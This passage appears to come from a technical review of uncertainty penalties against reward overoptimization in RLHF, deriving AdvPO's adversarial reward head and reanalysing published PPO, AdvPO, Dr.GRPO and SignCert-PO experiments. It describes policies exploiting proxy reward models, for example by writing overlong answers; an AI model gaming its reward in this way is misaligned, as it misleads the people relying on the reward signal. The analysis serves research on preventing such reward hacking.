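Hahami and colleagues present this as a principled default that saves experimenters from tuning a coefficient. However, it depends on using the same β in two places. In the policy's objective, β weights the penalty for moving away from the starting model, while in the adversary's problem it weights the penalty for distorting the reward distribution. They acknowledge that the two values need not be equal and say they equate them for simplicity. Zhang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their gold-reward experiments to provoke severe overoptimization, and the formula would give an infinite penalty there. In their experiments on human preference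 data they set it to 0.05, which gives a coefficient of 10.

Subtracting the uncertainty term is also a choice. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by exp(r/β). If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², averaging that weight over the uncertainty in r gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β), because very high possible rewards dominate the average. Hahami and colleagues also derive this result. A normally distributed reward is therefore compatible with either a bonus or a deduction for uncertainty, and the deduction comes from the decision to guard against an adversary.

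The formula can also penalize a response too heavily when the distribution isn't normal. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect response high and two low. As β shrinks, the exact robust reward approaches the lowest of the ten scores, while the normal approximation falls below that score and keeps falling.

### Whether the variance can be trusted

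The coefficient 1/(2β) requires σ to be calibrated, meaning that it matches the size of the reward model's actual errors. If σ is twice as large as it should be for every response, the deduction is four times too large. Unlike a fixed coefficient, a tuned one can compensate for this uniform error, and Hahami and colleagues suggest this may be part of why tuned penalties work. Neither can correct for σ being too large for some responses and too small for others.

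Ordinary preference labels are poor data for calibration because they record only which response won. A preference that 51% of people share can look identical to one that 99% share. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. Their paper is theoretical, and they do not test this on a language model.

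*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on calibration. One of the methods it compares is a Bayesian linear head, whose standard deviation for a response is √(e'H⁻¹e), where H is a data matrix built from chosen-minus-rejected differences. Elliptical uncertainty is therefore a candidate for the σ in Hahami and colleagues' formula. But to save computation, *RewardUQ* omits the weight that a Laplace approximation puts on each comparison, which is never more than 0.25. In directions with plenty of data, the unweighted variance is therefore at most a quarter of the weighted one, and a penalty with the prescribed coefficient would be too small by at least a factor of four.

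The Bayesian head, trained on one preference dataset and tested on a separate benchmark, predicted preference probabilities that were off by less than 0.1 on average and confidence bounds that were off by less than 0.01. The low error for the bounds doesn't show that they are narrow enough for a variance penalty, because the measure counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside them. Extremely wide bounds would score perfectly but make the penalty excessive. The head did much better on embeddings from a model already tuned for reward modeling than on embeddings from a general-purpose model.

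*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, where calibration is hardest to maintain. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to output an interval of possible rewards and use held-out data to adjust its width, so that the interval contains the true reward at a chosen rate. Their proof requires the held-out examples and the new responses to be exchangeable, which in practice means that both come from the same distribution. Policy training moves the distribution of responses away from that of the held-out data, so the guarantee no longer holds.

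### The AdvPO objective and its solution

A per-response penalty uses a separate worst reward head for each response. AdvPO requires one head for all of them. Zhang and colleagues would ideally search over every setting of the reward model's weights that is consistent with the data, but that search is intractable, so they keep the embedding fixed and vary only the head φ. The objective is

max over π, min over φ of { E_π[φ·e(x, y)] − E_ref[φ·e(x, y_ref)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_SFT) },

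where φ must satisfy (φ − φ̂)'M(φ − φ̂) ≤ b². The first average is over the policy's responses. The second is over reference responses, acceptable answers that serve as a point of comparison.

The inner minimization has an exact solution. Write g for the difference between the two average embeddings,

g = E_π[e(x, y)] − E_ref[e(x, y_ref)].

The KL term doesn't involve φ, so the worst head is simply the one that minimizes φ·g inside the ellipse. With a Lagrange multiplier λ* for the constraint (unrelated to the λ inside M), setting the derivative to zero gives g + λ*M(φ − φ̂) = 0, and hence

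φ_worst = φ̂ − M⁻¹g/λ*.

This head has to lie on the edge of the region, because a linear function has its minimum there. Putting it into the constraint gives g'M⁻¹g/λ*² = b², so

λ* = √(g'M⁻¹g) / b.

The pessimistic value of the policy, before the KL penalty, is then

φ̂·g − b·√(g'M⁻¹g).

It has the same form as the lower bound for a single response, with the batch deviation g in place of e. The reward for an individual response is its score under the worst head,

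φ_worst·e(x, y) = r(x, y) − e(x, y)'M⁻¹g/λ*.

As an algorithm, AdvPO is PPO with a reward head that changes from batch to batch. Before training, compute M from the preference data, invert it, and choose b. Then, for each batch:

1. Sample a response from the policy for every prompt, and compute the final-layer embeddings of these responses and of the reference responses.
2. Subtract the average reference embedding from the average policy embedding to get g.
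3. Compute M⁻¹g and λ* = √(g'M⁻¹g)/b. If g is exactly zero, keep the original head and skip the next step.
4. Set φ_worst = φ̂ − M⁻¹g/λ*.
5. Score every response in the batch with φ_worst.
6. Rescale the rewards if necessary, apply the KL penalty, and update the policy with PPO.

The last step can hold φ_worst fixed, even though changing the policy changes g and therefore the worst head. The derivative of b·√(g'M⁻¹g) with respect to g is M⁻¹g/λ*, which is exactly the correction already in φ_worst, so a fixed head gives the correct gradient for a small update. The method also needs slightly less computation than the per-response penalty, because it multiplies by M⁻¹ once per batch instead of once per response.

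The worst head φ_worst depends on the direction of g but not its size, because multiplying g by ten also multiplies λ* by ten. A policy that has barely moved away from the reference responses is therefore scored with a head as far from φ̂ as a policy that has moved a long way. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 64, and in a batch that small, sampling noise alone keeps g from being zero. When the policy is close to the references, the direction of g is largely random, and so is the correction to φ̂. Random corrections should mostly average out over many batches, but they add noise to training.

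AdvPO's objective has the same form as the pessimistic value that Zhu and colleagues defined in 2023. If their reference vector v is the average embedding of the reference responses, the two differ mainly in the KL penalty and in the data matrix, which Zhu and colleagues built from embedding differences. AdvPO's main contribution is the closed-form reward, which makes the objective usable in PPO with a neural reward model.

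### The role of the reference responses

For any fixed reward head, the references' average score is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. The references matter only because they affect which head is worst.

Suppose M is the identity matrix, b = 1, the policy's average embedding is (3, 1), and good answers to the same prompts average (3, 0). Without references, g is (3, 1), and the adversary lowers the head's first weight by 0.95 and its second by 0.32. Most of the correction then penalizes a large first coordinate, which good answers also have. With references, g is (0, 1), and the adversary lowers only the second weight, by 1, so the correction applies only to the coordinate where the policy differs from good answers.

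Features that depend only on the prompt also cancel when each prompt has its own reference, because both averages in g then cover the same prompts.

If the confidence region contains the true head, the policy's true average advantage over the references is at least φ̂·g − b·√(g'M⁻¹g). A policy whose average embedding matches that of the references has g = 0, so its score and uncertainty are both zero. The objective therefore favors moving away from the references only when the estimated gain exceeds its uncertainty. If the references are poor, the guarantee still holds but is of little use, and the penalty tends to keep the policy near poor answers.

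Zhang and colleagues give a slightly different explanation. They expand the policy's average score under the worst head and find a term, proportional to E_π[e]'M⁻¹E_ref[e], that draws the policy towards the references. They conclude that this guides the policy well if the references have a positive true reward on average. That condition is hard to interpret for a Bradley-Terry reward, because its zero point is arbitrary. The comparison with the references is easier to interpret, because any constant added to the reward cancels out.

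The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, including responses that people have marked as good or samples from the fine-tuned starting model. For their gold-reward experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the chosen response for each prompt in the preference dataset. These references give AdvPO information that ordinary PPO doesn't have, so they also tested PPO with references and AdvPO without them.

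### Why the batch penalty is smaller

Zhang and colleagues prove, in their Lemma 4.2, that AdvPO is less conservative than a per-response penalty with the same b. The proof rests on the triangle inequality. Write ‖v‖ for √(v'M⁻¹v). Expanding the square for any two vectors gives

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + 2u'M⁻¹v + ‖v‖² ≤ (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)²,

because u'M⁻¹v is at most ‖u‖·‖v‖, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. So the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. Now let g₁, …, gₙ be the deviations of the n responses in a batch, each measured from its reference response, or from zero if there are no references. Applying the inequality repeatedly and dividing by n gives

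b·‖(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n‖ ≤ b·(‖g₁‖ + … + ‖gₙ‖)/n.

The left side is AdvPO's penalty, and the right side is the average per-response penalty. They are equal only if all the deviations point in the same direction.

A more intuitive reason is that AdvPO's worst head lies inside the confidence region, so it can't lower any response's score by more than the worst head for that response alone would.

Suppose M is the identity, b = 1, there are no references, and a batch contains two responses with embeddings (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each response has an elliptical uncertainty of √10, so the average per-response penalty is about 3.16. The first coordinates cancel when the embeddings are averaged, leaving (0, 1), which has length 1, so AdvPO's penalty is 1.

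### Is less pessimism better?

Zhang and colleagues infer from the lemma that AdvPO should find better policies, since too much pessimism can hide the direction in which a policy should improve. AdvPO won most of its comparisons in their experiments, but the lemma does not explain why. Ordinary PPO has no penalty, so it is the least pessimistic method, yet it overoptimizes. Lowering b also makes a per-response penalty less pessimistic. The inequality holds only when both methods use the same b, and experimenters choose b by trial.

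The average size of a penalty is also a poor guide to its effect on learning. In the batch of two, the per-response penalty subtracts 3.16 points from both responses and AdvPO subtracts 1 point from both. Neither changes the gap between the responses, so both penalties have the same effect on what the policy learns from that batch. The methods affect learning differently when some responses are more familiar than others. The table adds a third response, (0, 1), which is much closer to the data. It shows the deductions under a per-response penalty and under two AdvPO heads, one computed from the balanced batch above and one from a batch with three responses at (3, 1) and one at (−3, 1).

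| Response | Elliptical uncertainty and per-response deduction | AdvPO deduction, balanced batch | AdvPO deduction, one-sided batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| (−3, 1) | 3.16 | 1.00 | −1.94 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The per-response penalty gives the familiar response a 2.16-point advantage over the other two, while AdvPO gives it no advantage in the balanced batch. AdvPO's value depends only on the average embedding, so a policy that always writes ordinary responses can receive exactly the same penalty as one that alternates between opposite extremes.

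This is reasonable if the true reward is linear in the embedding. An error in the head's first weight that overrates (3, 1) must underrate (−3, 1) by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the pair's average reward. A per-response penalty treats both responses as overrated by the full 3.16 points, but no single head in the confidence region is consistent with both errors. Xiong and colleagues had noted in their 2023 theory that this cancellation gives a tighter guarantee for the average.

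But the argument only works for linear errors. A neural reward model could overrate both kinds of unfamiliar response, and training favors whichever responses it overrates. The deviations in the embeddings would then cancel while the scoring errors add up. For example, a policy might give answers that are too long for simple questions and too short for difficult ones. If length corresponds to a direction in the embedding, these deviations can cancel across the batch even though both sets of answers are bad. A guarantee about the average reward also doesn't protect individual users from receiving one of the extreme responses.

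If the head scores (3, 1) much higher than the other response, PPO makes (3, 1) more common. The average embedding then moves towards it, so there is less cancellation and the penalty grows. The batch penalty is 1 when the two responses are equally common, 1.80 when three-quarters of the responses are (3, 1), and 3.16 when all of them are. AdvPO can therefore penalize a policy that drifts in one consistent direction, as usually happens when answers keep getting longer. It is weaker against several exploits that move the average embedding in different directions.

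The last column of the table also shows that, in the one-sided batch, (−3, 1) receives a bonus of 1.94 points, even though the data cover it as poorly as they cover (3, 1). The deduction, e'M⁻¹g/λ*, is negative whenever a response deviates in the opposite direction from the batch. A response with embedding (0, 0) has zero elliptical uncertainty and gets no adjustment, so the unfamiliar response gains 1.94 points on it. The bonus is therefore not just an effect of where zero lies on the reward scale.

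The bonus corrects the policy's drift by encouraging responses that move the average back. It can also push the policy toward unfamiliar responses on the other side. If those became common, g would reverse direction and the bonus would become a penalty, so the effect limits itself, perhaps with some oscillation. A response's bonus can never exceed its per-response penalty. But a developer who wants every unfamiliar response to lose reward cannot rely on AdvPO for that.

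### Choosing b

In theory, the probability that the confidence region contains the true head determines b. A high probability requires a large region, whose worst head may be so unfavorable that the policy learns little. A small region may exclude the true head and push the policy in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues found no way to determine the right size in advance, so they treated b² as a hyperparameter and tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 (b = 1, 2.24, 3.16 and 3.87).

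The tuned values are far below the radius of about 65 that the Bayesian version would need for a 95% region. They set the strength of a penalty, and the confidence level in the theorem does not measure how reliable the resulting policy is.

To choose among the four values, Zhang and colleagues tracked the average uncertainty of each training batch. Every 100 steps, they also had the policy answer a set of validation prompts and recorded the average reward. They picked the value that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest validation reward. The stability requirement is essential because the validation reward is also a proxy, and judging by it alone could favor too weak a penalty.

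The experiments with human preference data used a similar rule to choose checkpoints, but only for AdvPO. The checkpoint kept for ordinary PPO was the one with the highest validation reward, while the one kept for AdvPO had a high validation reward and no continuous rise in uncertainty. Part of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from stopping at a better time. Choosing PPO's checkpoint by the same uncertainty rule would separate this benefit from that of the adversarial reward.

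### Scaling the rewards

Zhang and colleagues started from PPO code that divides each reward by a running standard deviation of past rewards, a common way to keep updates at a steady size. They found that this standard deviation kept growing during training, so the rewards PPO received kept shrinking and learning slowed. Removing the division improved results.

Zhang and colleagues observed that, without rescaling, subtracting the penalty from the reward changes the size of the updates, much like lowering the learning rate. To compensate, they multiply the reduced reward by the ratio of its running mean before subtraction to its running mean after, which restores the original scale. If the mean falls from 4 to 3, for example, the factor is 4/3.

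This multiplies the score and the uncertainty penalty equally, so it leaves the trade-off between them unchanged but alters their trade-off with the KL penalty. Multiplying the reward by 4/3 has the same effect on the best policy as lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0375. An AdvPO run and a PPO run with the same nominal coefficient may therefore differ in how strongly they penalize moving away from the starting model, relative to the reward.

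A ratio of means also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. If the average reward is 2 and the average deduction is 1.5, the mean falls to 0.5 and the factor is 4. If the reward model had added 10 to every score, the same deduction would lower the mean from 12 to 10.5, and the factor would be about 1.14. If the average deduction were larger than the average reward, the factor would be negative and would reverse the policy's preferences, unless the code prevents this. A ratio of standard deviations would not depend on the zero point.

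GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that has replaced PPO in much recent work, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive factor therefore has no effect, which makes the compensation step unnecessary. But a single unreliable score can distort the standardized rewards of the whole group. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a helpful answer scores 8 and a wordy, misjudged answer scores 20, in a group of four with a mean of 9. After standardization, the helpful answer gets −0.15 and the wordy one gets +1.66, so training discourages the better response.

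A per-response penalty could fix this if it were applied before standardization. If it cut the wordy answer from 20 to 5 and left the others unchanged, the mean would fall to 5.25, and the helpful answer would end up above average. Pan and colleagues instead give uncertain responses less weight in the update. A penalty lowers an uncertain low score further and pushes the policy away from the response, while a small weight leaves the response with little effect on the update. Weighting is more cautious when the reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. A penalty is better suited to overoptimization, where training has already favored the responses that the reward model overrates.

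## Results of the PPO and AdvPO experiments

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested elliptical uncertainty on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, first against a gold reward and then on human preferences. Those models are small and old by current standards, so the results mainly show how the method behaved at that scale. AdvPO beat PPO in both tests, but on summarization most of its lead disappeared when PPO also received reference responses.

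### The gold-reward set-up

The experiments used two public datasets. Anthropic HH contains 170,000 dialogues with an AI assistant, each with two candidate responses and a label for the one a person preferred. TL;DR contains Reddit posts, each with a pair of summaries and a preference label. Zhang and colleagues used half of each preference dataset for reward modeling and the other half for policy training. They trained a 13-billion-parameter gold model on the human labels in the reward-modeling half, starting from Vicuna-13B for HH and LLaMA-13B for TL;DR. They then relabeled that half with the gold model and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on the new labels.

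They deliberately made these labels noisy by drawing each one at random with the Bradley-Terry probability implied by the gold scores, then mislabeling 30% of the pairs. If mislabeling means reversing the label, even an obviously better response wins only 70% of the time, and two independent labels for the same pair would agree at most 58% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so these labels are probably noisier than real ones. A proxy trained on them makes more errors, which leaves more for a penalty to correct.

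Elliptical uncertainty can't register this noise, because M contains no labels. Only the confidence radius b can allow for it.

The proxies reached an accuracy of 69% on HH and 76% on TL;DR. The TL;DR figure is above the 70% ceiling that reversed labels would impose, so Zhang and colleagues presumably measured it on labels without the added noise. They then trained policies for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty.

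### Does the uncertainty rise with the error?

During ordinary PPO training, Zhang and colleagues saved the policy's responses every 10 steps and compared each response's uncertainty with the absolute difference between its gold and proxy rewards. Elliptical uncertainty rose with this difference on both datasets. It also kept rising throughout training as the two rewards diverged.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, which based its uncertainty on how similar a response's embedding was to those of 2,000 random examples from the reward model's training data. Its uncertainty also rose with the reward difference, but in one run it leveled off after about 500 steps. They therefore used elliptical uncertainty in the rest of their work.

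If the experiments used the radial basis function kernel, which the paper describes as the most popular choice, the kernel explains the leveling off. It measures similarity as exp(−D²/2l²), where D is the distance between two embeddings and l is a length scale. With a single stored example and negligible noise, the Gaussian process variance at distance D is 1 − exp(−D²/l²), which is 0.63 at one length scale, 0.98 at two, and never more than 1. Once the policy's responses are far from every stored example, the variance therefore barely increases as they move further away, whereas elliptical uncertainty has no upper limit.

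These plots are encouraging, but they don't establish that a penalty would work. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each uncertainty measure to between 0 and 1, so the plots show whether uncertainty and error rise together, but not whether b√(e'M⁻¹e) is large enough to cover the error.

The absolute difference is also an awkward measure of error. Each reward model has an arbitrary zero point, and the paper describes no step to align the two scales. Label noise also compresses the proxy's scale. If 30% of labels are reversed, the best-fitting proxy shrinks a 4-point gap in gold reward to about 0.8 points, because the better response is preferred in only 69% of the noisy labels. Such a proxy would rank the responses perfectly and still differ from the gold model by several points on extreme responses.

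Policy drift during training could also make uncertainty and reward-model error grow together, even if uncertainty did not indicate which responses at a given step were scored least accurately. A per-response penalty depends on that information, so a better test would measure the correlation between uncertainty and error separately within each step, or among several responses to one prompt.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to this one, using a different measure of familiarity. They trained a reward model that also predicts the next token (word-piece) in the preference data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this model gave almost no probability. They then paired responses from PPO training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, and checked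 whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of the supported pairs and 58.1% of the unsupported pairs, so unfamiliar responses get less reliable scores, at least by this measure. Their experiment did not test whether elliptical uncertainty separates reliable scores from unreliable ones equally well.

### Gold rewards under PPO and AdvPO

Under PPO, the proxy reward climbed on both datasets while the gold reward rose and then fell. Under AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high and the policy stayed close to the starting model in KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues plot these results against training steps and against the square root of the KL divergence, but give no table of peak gold rewards.

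AdvPO clearly prevented the collapse that unconstrained PPO suffered. But keeping a policy close to its starting point prevents collapse for much the same reason as stopping training early. The gold-reward test did not include PPO with a well-chosen KL coefficient, which would have been a stronger baseline. It also left out the per-response penalty and PPO with references.

The reference responses also gave AdvPO extra information. They came from the half of the data that the gold model had not relabeled, so they reflected the original human preferences. PPO relied only on a proxy reward model trained on noisy labels.

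The gold and proxy models were also closely related. LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-7B come from the same family, and Vicuna-13B is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations that users shared online. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the HH policy and proxy on conversations from the same source. The experiment could therefore miss overoptimization that exploits biases the two reward models share.

### Comparisons on human preferences

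For the second test, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on the original human labels and restored the KL penalty. They compared the trained policies two at a time, on 200 prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. A response won if GPT-4 chose it both times. If the two verdicts differed or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided.

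This procedure handles GPT-4's tendency to favor a response because of its position well. It doesn't remove preferences that GPT-4 shows in both orders, since people saw only the cases GPT-4 left undecided. The paper does not report how many verdicts came from people.

The percentages convert directly to counts on HH. The table shows wins and losses for the first method named, along with the p-value from a two-sided sign test, calculated here from the published percentages. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven, excluding ties.

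| Comparison | HH: wins–losses | p | TL;DR: wins–losses | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty vs PPO | 67–54 | 0.28 | 71–27 | <0.001 |
| AdvPO without references vs PPO | 72–58 | 0.25 | 45–39 | 0.59 |
| AdvPO without references vs per-response penalty | 57–45 | 0.28 | 52–45 | 0.54 |
| AdvPO vs PPO | 62–40 | 0.04 | 75–18 | <0.001 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with references | 71–50 | 0.07 | 55–39 | 0.12 |
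| AdvPO vs per-response penalty | 72–49 | 0.045 | 67–30 | <0.001 |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without references | 73–61 | 0.34 | 74–17 | <0.001 |

In the TL;DR results, the percentages for the per-response penalty against PPO (70.3, 3.0 and 26.7) are impossible with exactly 100 prompts, but they match 71 wins, 3 ties and 27 losses out of 101. The published TL;DR figures for AdvPO without references against PPO add up to only 95%, but the result would still be within noise regardless of how the missing five cases came out.

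On HH, the per-response penalty won 55% of the decided comparisons against PPO, an advantage that could easily be chance. If the true rate were 55%, an experiment would need about 780 decided comparisons, or roughly 1,300 prompts at the observed rate of ties, to have an 80% chance of a significant result. AdvPO's 62–40 result against PPO is less likely to be chance, but it is one of seven comparisons on the same dataset. If the seven were independent and no method were better than any other, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 30% of the time. All seven differences favor the method that Zhang and colleagues expected to win, which is mildly reassuring, but the comparisons are not independent because they share the same few trained policies.

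The TL;DR results are much stronger. The per-response penalty beat PPO by 44 percentage points without using any references, so this is the paper's best evidence for elliptical uncertainty itself.

The choice of checkpoint could have inflated this margin. PPO's checkpoint was chosen by highest validation reward, a rule that selects an overoptimized policy if the proxy reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall. The paper gives no separate rule for the per-response penalty. AdvPO had the advantage of a checkpoint rule that accounted for rising uncertainty. It also had a tuned penalty, while PPO's KL coefficient stayed at 0.05.

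Response length may also have affected the results. The policies could write up to 512 tokens, far more than a summary of a Reddit post needs, and GPT-4 was instructed to reward conciseness when judging TL;DR summaries. If the PPO policy learned to write long summaries, any method that kept them short would win by a wide margin. The paper does not report response lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

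### How much the references contribute

On TL;DR, AdvPO beat PPO by 57 percentage points but beat PPO with references by only 16. Without references, AdvPO beat PPO by just 6 points and lost to the version with references by 57. Much of AdvPO's gain on this dataset therefore comes from the references. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to reference quality, which they describe as high on TL;DR and uneven on HH.

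The published results do not directly compare PPO with and without references, but they compare both with AdvPO. On TL;DR, ordinary PPO won 18 of 93 decided comparisons against AdvPO (19%), and PPO with references won 39 of 94 (41%). On HH, their win rates against AdvPO were almost equal, at 39% and 41%.

This improvement is surprising because subtracting reference scores doesn't change which policy is best under PPO's fixed reward head, though it can make training easier. Suppose typical answers score 5 on one prompt and 1 on another. An answer that scores 4.5 on the first is below average, and one that scores 1.5 on the second is above average, but PPO's value network has to learn this from experience. Subtracting the scores of typical references gives −0.5 and +0.5 immediately. If this happened, part of the gain attributed to AdvPO came from less noisy training rather than from accounting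 for reward-model uncertainty.

The fairest test of the adversarial reward head is therefore AdvPO against PPO with references. Neither dataset gives a significant result alone, but across both AdvPO has 126 wins and 89 losses (p = 0.014). The adversarial head probably helps, though the same doubts about checkpoints apply. The size of its contribution is much less certain than the 57-point figure suggests.

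Zhang and colleagues argue that AdvPO works better because it is less pessimistic than a per-response penalty. The table also lets us test this by comparing the per-response penalty with AdvPO without references, since neither uses reference responses. Across both datasets, AdvPO without references won 109 to 90, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

On TL;DR, results against common opponents favor the per-response penalty over AdvPO without references. Against PPO, the per-response penalty won 72% of decided comparisons and AdvPO without references won 54%. Against full AdvPO, they won 31% and 19%, respectively. Judges may be inconsistent across pairings, and each comparison involves only about 100 prompts, but these results don't support the idea that a smaller, batch-level penalty is better in itself. Full AdvPO clearly beat the per-response penalty on TL;DR,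 but it uses references and the per-response penalty doesn't.

### Independent tests

Dai and colleagues criticized the per-response penalty but did not include it among their baselines. They objected that it changes the ranking of familiar responses as well as unfamiliar ones, because every response has some uncertainty. Their own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), gives the lowest possible value to token choices that the preference data do not support and, where possible, leaves the value of other choices unchanged.

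Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ran AdvPO as a baseline for a new method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found no public code, so they implemented AdvPO from its paper. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. Their base algorithm was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

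The PPO and AdvPO experiments used gold models that were less closely related to the proxies than those in the 2024 experiments. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1 for the two smallest policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger TL;DR policies. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's response to a reference response from the dataset. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. Entries without them are from single runs, except those for the starting model, which omit a small variation.

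| Task and policy | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 47.0 ± 2.6% | 60.0 ± 2.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | 58.1 ± 1.0% | 66.0 ± 1.9% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 69.1% | 72.0 ± 4.2% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 90.0% | 91.2 ± 0.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 36.0 ± 7.0% | 48.6 ± 2.1% |
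| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 48.6 ± 0.9% | 50.8 ± 3.4% |

AdvPO beat Dr.GRPO by 26 points on Pythia 1B, where Dr.GRPO had overoptimized badly. Ono and colleagues had tuned Dr.GRPO's KL penalty for this model by trying six coefficients and keeping the best. The original gold-reward test did not compare AdvPO with a tuned KL baseline. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, AdvPO lost by about 9 points. Only these two differences were clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, summarization training worked well without an uncertainty penalty, and AdvPO made no difference.

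On AlpacaFarm, by contrast, training with Dr.GRPO made both policies worse than the models they started from. AdvPO prevented most or all of this decline, but its policies were still only about as good as the starting models.

All of these figures describe policies at the end of training. Ono and colleagues note that Dr.GRPO's gold reward on Pythia 1B peaked earlier and then declined, so a run stopped at the peak would have done better than 21%. They compared that peak with their own method but not with AdvPO, so it is unclear how much of AdvPO's 26-point lead would remain if Dr.GRPO were stopped early.

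The variation between runs also matters for the older results. On AlpacaFarm, AdvPO's win rate with the smaller model had a standard deviation of 7 points across runs. A sign test on prompts measures uncertainty about two particular trained policies and does not account for variation between training runs. The 6- to 12-point margins on HH could therefore be even less reliable than their p-values indicate.

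Ono and colleagues also had a second model, Gemma-3-27B, judge the Pythia 1B policies. With this judge, AdvPO's win rate fell from 47.0% to 25.1%, and Dr.GRPO's fell from 21.0% to 13.3%. AdvPO still led, but by 12 points instead of 26. The original judge had labeled the proxy reward model's training data, so the larger lead may partly reflect preferences that the policies learned from that judge.

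The settings for every method were those that gave the best gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. AdvPO's b² was chosen from the same four values as in the original study. This shows each method near its best, but a developer without a gold model would have to choose settings less accurately. Responses were limited to 53 or 63 tokens, which left little room for them to grow excessively long, as Zhang and colleagues' 512-token limit allowed. If limiting length is one of AdvPO's main benefits, this test would understate that benefit.

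Ono and colleagues also reimplemented BSPO, which did worse than AdvPO in five of the six settings. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, where BSPO won 78.3% of comparisons. These results give at most weak support to Dai and colleagues' objection to penalties that affect familiar responses.

SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues' own method, did better than AdvPO in all six settings, though by only 1 to 3 points in three of them. It asks how far the reward head would have to move before a response switched from above the group's average score to below it, or the reverse. If A is the response's score minus the group average, e its embedding and ē the group's average embedding, that distance is |A| / ‖e − ē‖. The method then multiplies A by

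1 − ε·‖e − ē‖ / |A|,

where ε sets the strength of the correction. For a response that scores above average, this amounts to subtracting ε·‖e − ē‖. It is a per-response penalty with the identity matrix in place of M and the group's average embedding as the reference. For a response that scores below average, the method adds the same amount, so an unreliable low score does less to discourage the response.

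Subtracting ē also removes the prompt's contribution to the embedding, which subtracting a single reference vector for the whole dataset cannot do. The method doesn't need the reward model's training data, so it also doesn't account for which directions those data covered well. Ono and colleagues derive a version that includes this information by using the Laplace approximation's matrix of weighted embedding differences.

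The SignCert-PO paper argues that AdvPO's weakness is that it uses one worst-case reward head for all responses, which ignores how reliable each individual score is. In a small simulation with eight possible responses, two of which the proxy overrated, a shared adversary reduced the damage, but SignCert-PO reached a higher true reward. That adversary used ordinary distance instead of M, so it lacked the information about data coverage that AdvPO depends on. In the language-model experiments, which are more relevant, SignCert-PO also did better than AdvPO, even though it assumes a separate worst case for each response, which is more pessimistic than a shared one. Zhang and colleagues' argument about pessimism would predict the opposite, although the two methods differ in several other ways.

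AdvPO was also slower than Dr.GRPO. A training step took 10.9 seconds on Pythia 1B, compared with 7.5 for Dr.GRPO, and 16.3 seconds on Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 10.7. Multiplying by M⁻¹ is too small a calculation at this scale to explain the increase of about 50%, which Ono and colleagues attribute to the modified optimization procedure. If computing embeddings for the reference responses accounts for much of the increase, a developer could save that time by computing them once before training, since the reward model stays frozen.

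## Penalizing distance from the starting model's responses

Elliptical uncertainty penalties are based on distance from the preference data, where the reward model is assumed to be reliable. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use the starting model's responses as the reliable region instead. They lower a response's reward according to its distance from those responses, measured in a compressed layer of the reward model. In their experiments, the penalty helped considerably on safety prompts and only a little on ordinary requests. Most of the improvement over unpenalized PPO came from the compressed layer.

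### A reward model with an information bottleneck

The method needs the reward model that *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. InfoRM restricts how much information about a response can reach the score. An encoder turns the language model's final hidden state, 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B, into a vector s, usually of 128 numbers. A small neural network g, the decoder, turns s into a score.

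A short vector can still hold a lot of detail if its numbers are precise, so the encoder also adds noise. For each response it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate, and training draws s from that normal distribution. The ideal objective is

maximize I(S; Y) − η · I(X; S | Y),

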